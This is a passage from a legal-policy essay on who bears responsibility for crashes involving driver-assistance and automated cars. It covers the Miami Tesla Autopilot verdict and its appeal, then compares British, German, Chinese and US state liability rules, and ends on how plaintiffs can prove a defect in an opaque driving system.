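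Causation was harder to show. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings thought he had expected the car to "pick up his slack", but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's on-screen messages confused drivers. Alan Moore never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have come on. That left the argument that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, because a man who has to steer is less likely to bend down to the floor at 62 miles per hour. Nobody can prove that about one driver on one evening, but a civil jury only has to find it more likely than not, and the research on drivers who use driver assistance makes it believable.

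The warning claim was more evenly balanced. Tesla displayed a message about keeping hands on the wheel each time a driver switched on the automatic steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard also showed McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The Chamber adds that Florida law requires no warning about an obvious danger, and that everyone knows what can happen to a driver who looks for a phone on the floor. The danger of looking away is obvious, but it is much less obvious that a car can detect a parked vehicle straight ahead and do nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that the radar would detect large or metallic objects and start braking whether or not Autopilot was on. There is no evidence that McGee heard him say so, and McGee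 did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car.

The plaintiffs could make most of this case without explaining how Autopilot's networks interpreted the scene. Engineers choose where the software lets a driver switch Autopilot on and how it checks that he is watching, and they can describe those choices in plain words.

### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs needed to know what the car had detected. When a Tesla crashes, its computer sends the company a "snapshot" of sensor and driving data. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, but Tesla said that it had searched its servers and that the snapshot had never arrived.

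In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker working for the plaintiffs searched a copy of the contents and within minutes found the snapshot data, marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that it had had the data all along.

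The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge to rule for them without a trial, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. Bloom refused. She found too little evidence that Tesla had acted wilfully, called its failure negligent, and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and analysing the data (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). In her view, the delay had not damaged their case because they had received everything three months before the trial. A Florida state judge did find Tesla's conduct wilful in October 2025, as some later reports say, but that was in a different lawsuit and concerned test records that Tesla had failed to hand over. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes that order.

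At the trial, both sides relied on the video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. These accounts could both be true, and a jury that accepted both would have good reason to split the blame.

The plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without the snapshot. A readable model would not have helped them then, because they lacked access to the recording. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

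### A third of the blame

After a three-week trial the jury took less than a day. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, which divides like this:

| | Full compensation | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.00 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
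| Angulo | $70.00 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129.00 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under Florida law, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages, so Tesla does not owe McGee's share. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, by contrast, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim.

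Tesla bore a third of the blame but was ordered to pay almost three-quarters of the $329 million in total damages. The punitive award accounts for the difference, so it has been the main subject of dispute since the verdict. Condon reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Later that month Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that evidence about the missing data, Musk's statements and other accidents had prejudiced the jury. Failing that, it wanted the compensation cut to at most $69 million. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending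 in August 2026.

### Must a carmaker add what other carmakers leave out?

Florida courts use both usual tests for a design defect, consumer expectations and reasonable alternatives, and must judge the product by what engineers knew when the company made it. In a brief filed on 9 July 2026, the Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that geofencing, driver cameras and braking for obstacles outside the lane were not customary in 2019, so buyers did not expect them.

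The Chamber also objects to the incentive that the plaintiffs' argument creates. The plaintiffs say that a car with Autopilot needs these features, but not that every car does. On that view, Tesla could have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance at all. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax". It also warns that jurors judge old designs by present-day standards, and gives the example of seat belts. The three-point belt dates from 1959, and by 1968 every new American car had to have seat belts of some kind.

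An uncommon feature can still be a reasonable alternative. Since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose driver assistance tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Two of the three missing features were on the market, then, before McGee bought his Tesla. The Chamber is more persuasive about the third, since a car that brakes for everything near its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily. But in this case the obstacle was directly ahead. The road ended at the junction, and the video shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

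The argument about incentives assumes that Autopilot makes driving safer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group that also supports Tesla, cites insurance research linking driver assistance to fewer crashes. But driver assistance includes automatic emergency braking, and when the IIHS studied partial automation separately, it found no convincing evidence of a benefit. If a feature makes drivers less attentive, it seems fair to expect the company that sells it to add safeguards that an ordinary car doesn't need.

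### How much punishment?

The Foundation's brief deals only with punitive damages. Florida allows them on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts have compared to manslaughter. The Foundation says that no Florida court has approved them where a company complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the danger, and was less to blame than someone else. It relies mainly on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was "state-of-the-art" and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned what a plaintiff may plead before trial. The Foundation replies that the plaintiff in that case had already finished gathering evidence.

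Compliance with SAE's automation levels proves less than the Foundation suggests, because a system can be Level 2 whether it is monitored well or badly. The ignored recommendations and the 23 strikeouts also count against Tesla. Bloom ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life". But the threshold is very high, and the jurors made no specific findings about what Tesla's managers knew or intended.

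Even if the appeals court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied that cap to the full $129 million, for a maximum of $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, for a maximum of $127.71 million. They cite a 2023 case in which a jury set compensation at $300,000 and found a tobacco company half responsible. The Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. The Foundation also argues that when compensation is already large and the conduct was not heinous, the US Constitution doesn't allow punitive damages to exceed compensation.

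| What the appeals court might do | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap the punishment at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit it to one times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Strike out the punishment only | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

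The court could also clear Tesla entirely or order a new trial. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked for either outcome in a joint brief, or for the three-to-one cap if Tesla loses on liability, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They argue that excessive punishment deters useful inventions. Of the arguments on Tesla's side, the one for the cap looks most likely to succeed, because it rests on a recent decision of Florida's highest court and doesn't require the judges to reconsider the jury's findings about Autopilot.

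The plaintiffs want the cap measured against the whole $129 million. More broadly, they argue that Autopilot encouraged the recklessness that Tesla blames on McGee. One of their lawyers, Adam Boumel, said that Tesla had put a defective system on the roads before it was ready. In response, the Foundation cites cases in which courts refused to hold Apple liable for distracted iPhone users, or a maker of in-truck messaging systems liable for a distracted trucker. The comparison is weak because neither product steered the vehicle while its user looked away.

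Tesla's side has also tried to change the law. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

Few other verdicts are likely to resolve these questions soon, because Tesla has gone back to settling cases. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a confidential settlement over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The California judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed. Bloom had dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim in the Florida case, so a California trial would have tested Tesla's marketing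 much more directly.

### When prosecutors charge the driver

A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed the offence, without dividing guilt into percentages. A company's contribution to the crash is rarely a defence.

In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, probably the first American felony case against someone using a widely sold driver assistance system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. Tesla faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors in the Tempe case likewise charged the operator but not Uber.

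The most recent case is still open. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the Harris County sheriff's office arrested a 44-year-old man after a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman. He is charged with manslaughter and has not been convicted. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that he overrode the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance, and notes that NHTSA is also investigating.

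McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, but he never pressed it more than 20% of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as he approached the junction, so he and the car were driving together. If the NTSB's finding about the Texas crash holds up, the driver there controlled the speed alone, and little of the blame he faces would be for what the car did. Why the Texas driver pressed the pedal is a separate question that may decide whether he is guilty of anything.

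### A gap, or a crumple zone?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias feared that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The maker of a learned system has less control than a programmer who writes every rule, because the system's behaviour comes from data and may keep changing after the sale. The operator has even less. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

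The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) expected the wrong person to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* she compared the human operator to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a collision. That part protects the people inside the car, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human, who had only limited control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, when the valve was stuck open.

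The Miami verdict is a problem for Matthias's argument. Perhaps nobody at Tesla could have predicted how the network would respond to a Tahoe parked beyond a junction, but Tesla did decide to let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its manual ruled out. Jurors could blame the company for that decision without understanding the network. Ford made a similar choice when it decided that its cruise control would ignore certain stationary vehicles at high speed. Many failures that seem to come from an opaque system depend on a documented human decision.

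His gap could still arise after a different kind of crash. Suppose a maker has tested its car thoroughly, confined it to suitable roads and monitored the driver well, but the network fails to detect a cyclist, the car hits them, and no one can find out why. If the driver was attentive and had no time to react, it is hard to see whom to blame. The cyclist can still receive compensation, because strict liability does not require blame. Courts could not award punitive damages or convict anyone of a crime, and probably should not.

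Elish's theory fits the criminal cases better, although it has to be applied with care. McGee had sped up, and he had 11 seconds of clear road, which is not limited control in any ordinary sense. The operator in Tempe, whose job was to watch, had at least two seconds. These drivers did something wrong, and a theory of misplaced blame should not excuse them. But Elish explains well how the blame can stop with them. Driver assistance leaves the whole legal duty with a human whose attention it tends to weaken, so after almost any crash the company can point to a driver who was not watching. That was Tesla's main defence in Miami, and the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver. Prosecutors in Gardena and Tempe could not have asked for such a split, and to charge the company they would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had committed a crime.

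### Whom do people blame?

Jurors bring intuitions about machines to court. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. One of them drove, and the other could step in to correct a mistake.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that made it. When both did, because one drove badly and the other failed to step in, people blamed the machine less. The researchers took this as a sign that the public will react too weakly to faults in automated cars. They warned that the cars may not become safe enough if juries set the standards for shared control, and suggested that national legislation might do better.

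The Miami jury's decision to put 67% of the blame on McGee fits the results of these experiments. But an unbiased jury might have decided the same about a man who sped towards a stop sign with his head below the dashboard, so the verdict cannot confirm the theory. The $200 million award, however, does not look like a weak reaction. Participants in the experiments read a short description of a car, while the Miami jurors spent three weeks hearing about a company, what it had told its customers and which recommendations it had ignored. The jurors may have found it much easier to be angry with Tesla than with Autopilot. Most drivers and victims will never get such a hearing, because their cases will settle or a prosecutor will charge only the driver.

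## Laws that make the maker answer while the system drives

The Miami jury heard three weeks of evidence before dividing the blame for one crash. Some governments have tried to decide in advance who is responsible for crashes involving cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. Their laws assign responsibility according to whether the system was driving at the time. A car's log can show that, so nobody has to explain why the network acted as it did.

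Responsibility for an offence, which the state may punish, is separate from responsibility for compensating the victim. If a car runs a red light and injures someone, a law can make the maker answer for the offence without changing who pays the hospital bill.

Suppose Ruth, the florist, buys a new car with conditional automation. It drives her along a motorway while she reads. Heavy rain begins, and the car issues a takeover request that gives her ten seconds. She has headphones on and doesn't react. Three seconds after the time runs out, the car, still slowing down, hits Paul, who is standing beside his broken-down van.

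### Britain: the insurer pays and a company answers

Parliament dealt with compensation first, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under section 2, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driver's seat. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker (section 5).

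The Act's exceptions mostly affect Ruth. She gets nothing for her own injuries if the accident happened entirely because she let the car start driving itself when she shouldn't have (section 3). If she skipped a software update that she knew was critical to safety, her policy can exclude her own claim, but the insurer still has to pay Paul (section 4). His payment is reduced only if he was careless himself.

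An insurer that wants its money back from the maker may still have to prove a defect in an opaque system. It is much better placed to do so than Paul, because it can hire engineers, wait for years and compare many similar crashes.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene (sections 1 and 3). Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances with general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard (section 6). This will probably be the carmaker or the software developer.

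While the system drives, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" (section 46), and section 47 protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives. Instead, the company answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorisation. The regulator only has to establish what the car did, because under section 44 a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, assuming nobody can prove anything about that driver's state of mind.

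Ruth's protection has limits. She must still be sober and hold a licence, because section 47 does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. Under section 48, she can also face penalties for unpaid tolls, for where the car is parked after she chooses to leave it, and for how the car drives if she tampered with it to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

The most important exception in her case concerns the takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". Under section 7, ministers must set requirements for any car that has to be able to issue one. Anyone who may legally sit in the driver's seat, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the request. The car must allow enough time to take over, drive safely in the meantime, signal when the time is up, and deal safely with a person who does not respond.

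Ruth keeps her protection for the full ten seconds. After that, the law treats her like any driver who sat at the wheel and did nothing (sections 48 and 49), unless the crash resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. She has a good argument that it did, since the car hit a stationary van while slowing down. Once she produces enough evidence to raise the point, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt (section 51). But she must first prove that the system was driving, so her defence depends on the car's records, which can be hard to obtain, as the Key Largo plaintiffs found.

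Much of this is not yet in operation. Ministers cannot authorise any car under the 2024 Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and the government expects the whole system to be in place in the second half of 2027. Passenger services are further ahead. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the rules on permits for taxi-like and bus-like services took effect in May 2026, and the first pilot services were due to carry passengers later that year.

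### Germany: the keeper pays, whoever was driving

Germany had less to change, because its main rule on compensation has never depended on who was driving. Since 1909, German law has made the keeper of a car strictly liable for the harm it causes on the road. The keeper is roughly the person who uses the car as their own and pays its running costs. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), only an event such as a natural disaster excuses the keeper. Paul can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The driver is liable too, unless she proves she was not at fault (section 18).

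A 2017 amendment allowed drivers to use conditional automation. Under section 1a, Ruth is still legally the driver while the system steers, but section 1b allows her to turn her attention away from the road. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts her to, or when obvious circumstances, which might include a burst tyre, show that the system can no longer cope. Her headphones could therefore count against her even before the car prompts her.

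The amendment also doubled the cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident when automation causes the harm. Section 63a requires the car to record the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, the car requests a takeover, or the system develops a fault. A court can use these records to determine who had control without relying on anyone's memory.

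A further amendment in 2021 allowed cars without a driver in approved areas. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or shut the car down but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The car's keeper must also insure this person.

If Ruth herself were injured, she would be less well protected than in Britain. The keeper's strict liability does not cover anyone who was operating the car, so she would need separate insurance or a claim against the maker.

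### China: the maker answers for violations

On 25 August 2026, China's legislature held the first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated cars. Under the draft, the maker or importer would be responsible for traffic violations a car commits while its automation is active. A company that thinks a violation had nothing to do with the automation would have to prove it, Xinhua reports. If the automation is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the driver would be responsible under the ordinary rules. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor interviewed by China Youth Daily, thinks this clear distinction will help prevent exaggerated advertising.

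Under the draft, makers must stop the automation from switching on outside the conditions they designed it for. To help buyers understand the system, they must also train owners, supply manuals and videos in plain language, and describe those conditions truthfully in their advertising.

The rule about violations covers things like fines. A separate article covers compensation. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit, and when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the "motor vehicle side" pays the rest. Its share falls if the victim was at fault, and is at most 10% if the motor vehicle side was not at fault. The article does not specify whether that side means the owner or the maker when a system was driving, or what would count as fault by a network. Another article makes producers liable for crashes that defective vehicles cause, but someone has to prove the defect.

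Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the chapter, accepts that it does not fully deal with compensation, product liability or criminal liability, and says responsibility during a handover is also unresolved (Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026)). Wang Ying of Renmin University told Xinhua that the drafters chose a framework and left some room because the technology changes quickly. That is a fair reason to leave out technical detail, but victims need to know whom to claim from however the technology develops.

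Wu reports that rules for China's earlier trials put the main responsibility for accidents on the organisation using the car. The rules also required special liability insurance of at least 5 million yuan for each Level 3 or 4 car. The new draft leaves insurance details to later regulations. The public could comment until 26 September 2026, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese bills usually have three readings, so the handover rules may still change.

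### American states: a legal operator, but no promise of payment

The United States has no national law on who is legally responsible for an automated car, so states have written their own. Florida treats an automated driving system as the car's operator whenever it is engaged. In 2017, Texas made the system's owner the operator for the purposes of traffic law. Neither rule guarantees a victim compensation. A Florida court could not make software pay Paul, so he would still have to prove that a person was negligent or that the product was defective.

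Michigan goes further for fleets that carmakers run themselves. A 2016 law requires the maker to assume liability for each incident in which its system is at fault. The law comes closest to making the maker pay, but someone still has to decide what "at fault" means for a machine.

California regulates driverless cars mainly through permits. A company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles and must have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. For years the police could not ticket a driverless car, because the law was written for human drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can use it as evidence when reviewing the company's permit.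 Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This rule addresses the problem of driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire engines, which crash statistics don't record.

### The same thirteen seconds under four laws

The table applies these rules to Ruth's crash. The first three rows show who answers for the driving, and the last shows how Paul gets his money.

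| Moment | Britain | Germany | China's draft | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is driving | The authorised company | Ruth is legally the driver but may look away | The maker or importer | The system is the legal operator |
| Takeover request, ten seconds running | The authorised company | Ruth must take over without delay | The maker or importer, if the automation is still active | The system, if still engaged |
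| Time is up, no response | Ruth, unless the car failed to deal safely with her silence | Ruth, for not taking over | No specific rule for handovers | The system, if still engaged |
| Paul's compensation | The insurer pays without proof of fault | The keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault | Compulsory insurance, then the "motor vehicle side" | Paul must prove negligence or a defect |

British law gives Ruth the clearest deadline. Its length is very important because takeover times vary so much between drivers. German law sets no fixed deadline, so a court would have to decide whether she reacted without delay. The deadline matters much less for Paul. Even if a British court decided that the car was no longer driving itself when the ten seconds ended, Ruth's ordinary motor insurance would cover her negligence. Paul would then have to prove that she was careless, which the headphones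 would make fairly easy.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system switches itself off just before a crash. Autopilot did this in Key Largo, 1.65 seconds before the impact. The switch-off did not change who was legally driving, but at Level 3 it could. A car on a motorway covers about 50 metres in 1.65 seconds, and Ruth would not have time to look up, understand what is happening and stop. If responsibility passed to her when the system switched off, she would become the legal driver when it was too late to prevent the crash.

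Under section 47 of the British Act, Ruth commits no offence if the crash results from something the car did while she was the user-in-charge, provided that she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. Such a driver could do little in 1.65 seconds. The insurer probably has to pay, since the 2018 Act includes accidents that a self-driving car only partly causes. In Germany, the keeper's liability is the same whether the system was on or off, and the recorded time of the switch would help Ruth prove that she was not at fault.

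The Chinese draft covers violations that occur while automation is "active", so a maker could argue that the driver was back in charge if the system switched off just before a crash. Wu reports that people in the industry expect that regulators will have to clarify this. Zheng Fei told Sixth Tone that makers could deactivate a system or tamper with it to avoid liability, and wants clearer rules on how long makers must keep data and how they must protect it. A simple remedy would be to count automation as active if it was on shortly before the crash. The American regulator NHTSA already does this with a 30-second window, but only to decide which crashes companies must report.

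### A line that drivers may not be able to see

These laws treat driver assistance and automation very differently. A driver can read a book while an automated system drives, but may face prosecution for doing so while using driver assistance. Yet the two kinds of car can feel much the same from the driver's seat. Ford's BlueCruise, which British drivers have been able to use on some motorways since 2023, is hands-free but still only driver assistance.

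Britain enforces the distinction between self-driving cars and other cars partly through advertising rules. According to Simmons & Simmons, regulations that take effect on 7 January 2027 reserve eight terms for cars that the government has listed or authorised as self-driving: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The restriction covers marketing aimed at users in the UK and includes grammatical variants of the terms. A company may still call a single feature "autonomous emergency braking", as long as it does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

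Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" contains a reserved term, so a company could not use it to market a driver-assistance car to British buyers. "Autopilot" and "hands-free" are not reserved, but a broader offence in section 79 of the 2024 Act may still cover them. It applies to business communications, whatever their wording, that are likely to mislead users into thinking an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself. In the advertisement for Ruth's first car, the picture of a smiling driver with folded arms could well break that rule on its own.

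These rules should reduce one cause of misplaced trust, but they won't help much with drivers who know exactly what they have bought, as the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio apparently did.

### Most cars stay on the driver's side

One objection is that these laws protect very few drivers. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) cites an industry ministry figure that 70.5% of passenger cars, presumably new ones, had Level 2 systems in 2026. Level 3 cars had only begun to use public roads in designated areas. The draft's most widely reported rule would therefore change nothing for nearly all drivers of cars with these systems.

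Makers also have some choice about whether they or the driver will be responsible. The British test begins by asking whether the car was designed "with the intention" that it travel autonomously, and a company must seek authorisation before it takes on the duties. A maker could build a system that hardly ever needs help, call it driver assistance and leave the driver responsible. Its customers would then have to supervise a car that seldom fails, a task people do badly.

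Makers also have some commercial reason to accept responsibility. Many buyers would pay more for a car that legally lets them read, and the advertising rules stop a maker from promising that freedom while the driver remains responsible. But a company may give up those sales if it expects the extra liability to cost more than they bring in. A legislature could reduce the incentive to avoid that liability by giving makers of driver assistance firm duties too, such as stricter driver monitoring or geofencing.

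German law shows that Paul's compensation need not depend on the line. If Ruth's first car, which had driver assistance, had hit him in Germany, the keeper's insurer would have owed him compensation whether she was reading a message or watching the road. In Britain he would have to show that she was careless. If she had been watching and had no time to react, he could claim only against the maker, and he would have to prove that the car was defective.

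## Proving a defect in a system that cannot be explained

Paul must prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused his injury, and the maker usually holds the records he needs. A court can order the maker to hand them over, but a court order can't produce an explanation of the system's behavior if nobody has one.

Paul may be able to prove a defect without an explanation of the system. The court has to decide whether the car was less safe than it should have been, and whether a safer car would not have harmed him. Both questions are mainly about what the car did, which the records often show.

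### What the records can establish

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and other basic readings from the last few seconds before a crash. Cars with driver assistance may keep much more, including video, the objects the software detected and the path it planned.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | How fast the car was going and whether it braked | What the sensors picked up |
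| Sensor and software logs | What the system detected, and when | Why the network missed something |
| Replay with one thing changed | Whether that thing made the difference | Whether the car was safe enough |
| Records from the whole fleet | How often the same failure happens | What happened in this crash |

Suppose the logs show that Paul was in the camera's view from 40 metres away, but the software never listed him as an object. Ruth's car was travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If it had braked hard half a second after he came into view, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, well short of him. Paul can therefore show that the missed detection caused his injury without knowing anything about the network's weights. Ruth's glance at her phone was also a cause, since she could have braked too, and an injury can legally have more than one cause.

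A replay can test what the missed detection depended on. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software, check that it misses Paul again, and then change one thing in the data. If the software detects him when they add a light to his bicycle, the missing light made the difference, and the maker will argue that Paul was partly at fault. If it detects him when they brighten the sky, the maker has to explain why it let drivers use the system at dusk.

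A replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car brakes, because its camera would then see a different scene from the recorded one. Engineers have to generate new images, and the network may react to flaws in them. A replay also can't show how quickly Ruth would have looked up at an alarm that her car didn't have. Engineers need the exact software version too, which the maker may have replaced across its fleet within weeks. A newer version that detects Paul has limited value as proof, because American federal courts generally do not accept a later fix as proof of an earlier defect.

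### Could LIME or Shapley values prove the cause?

Grozdanovski (2024) argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that explainable AI is necessary for causal explanations of the harm AI systems do. The usual explanation methods are poorly suited to this, because courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defect, while Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the system's output.

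Suppose the car brakes when its network is at least 50% confident that someone is in the way. Its confidence is normally 80% for a person at Paul's distance. Low sun or dark clothing alone would cut that to 60%, but together they cut it to 10%. The Shapley method splits the 70-point loss equally between them. An expert who added back the sun's 35 points would get 45%, and might tell the jury that the car would have hit Paul even on a cloudy evening. But running the network without the low sun gives 60%, so the car would have braked.

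Two experts could run LIME on the same network with different sampling ranges and honestly disagree. American federal judges must check that an expert's method is reliable and may ask how often it errs, but nobody has a good general answer. Either method could still help an engineer decide what to change in a replay, which would then be the evidence.

Grozdanovski's argument is stronger for disputes about the reasons behind a decision, such as a claim that a bank's network discriminated. Even in those disputes, running the network on an altered file usually provides better evidence than a chart of weights.

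### Crash reports without the story

Before anyone can collect this evidence, someone has to suspect that the system played a part. In the United States, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires makers to report a driver-assistance crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA publishes the data, but makers may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the system's version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the description of what happened. NHTSA withholds these fields until its chief counsel has ruled on the request.

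Tesla asks to withhold its description of almost every crash. Lambert (2026) calculates in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has withheld 99.9% of its descriptions, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Its cars probably cover more miles with driver assistance on, and NHTSA warns that makers with better data links learn of more of their crashes, so Tesla's share of reports doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous.

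Journalists at Electrek have been matching the remaining fields, such as the city, time and vehicle, to local news reports. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two matched crashes from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance on was stopped in a live freeway lane at night when another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver may have fallen ill or stopped responding to warnings, in which case the car may have stopped as its engineers intended. The withheld description might show which happened, and with the software version, investigators could look for similar stops elsewhere. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the same investigation had matched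 three more fatal crashes by November 2026.

Trade secrets deserve some protection, since a rival could learn from a detailed account of how each software version fails. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts this in its comments to NHTSA but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It also objects that makers have to report only the crashes they learn about. Ford collected data from its cars to monitor BlueCruise but had not set up the system to send crash data. The company learned of the fatal Philadelphia crash a month later, from investigators. Consumer Reports wants any maker that can receive such data to have a duty to check it for crashes.

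A lawsuit can uncover redacted information, because American plaintiffs may demand documents from the other side before trial. But the families first need a reason to sue and a lawyer willing to take the case. European victims may face a similar obstacle. Popa reports that when the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, it sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

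### Europe's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Cars already on the market stay under the old rules, although a later software update that substantially changes a car may bring it under the new ones.

Article 4 makes software a product, whether it runs in a car or on a remote server. The recitals, which precede the articles and guide courts in reading them, treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, 2024). Victims can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for financial loss or discrimination alone, so the directive does not cover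 a rejected loan applicant.

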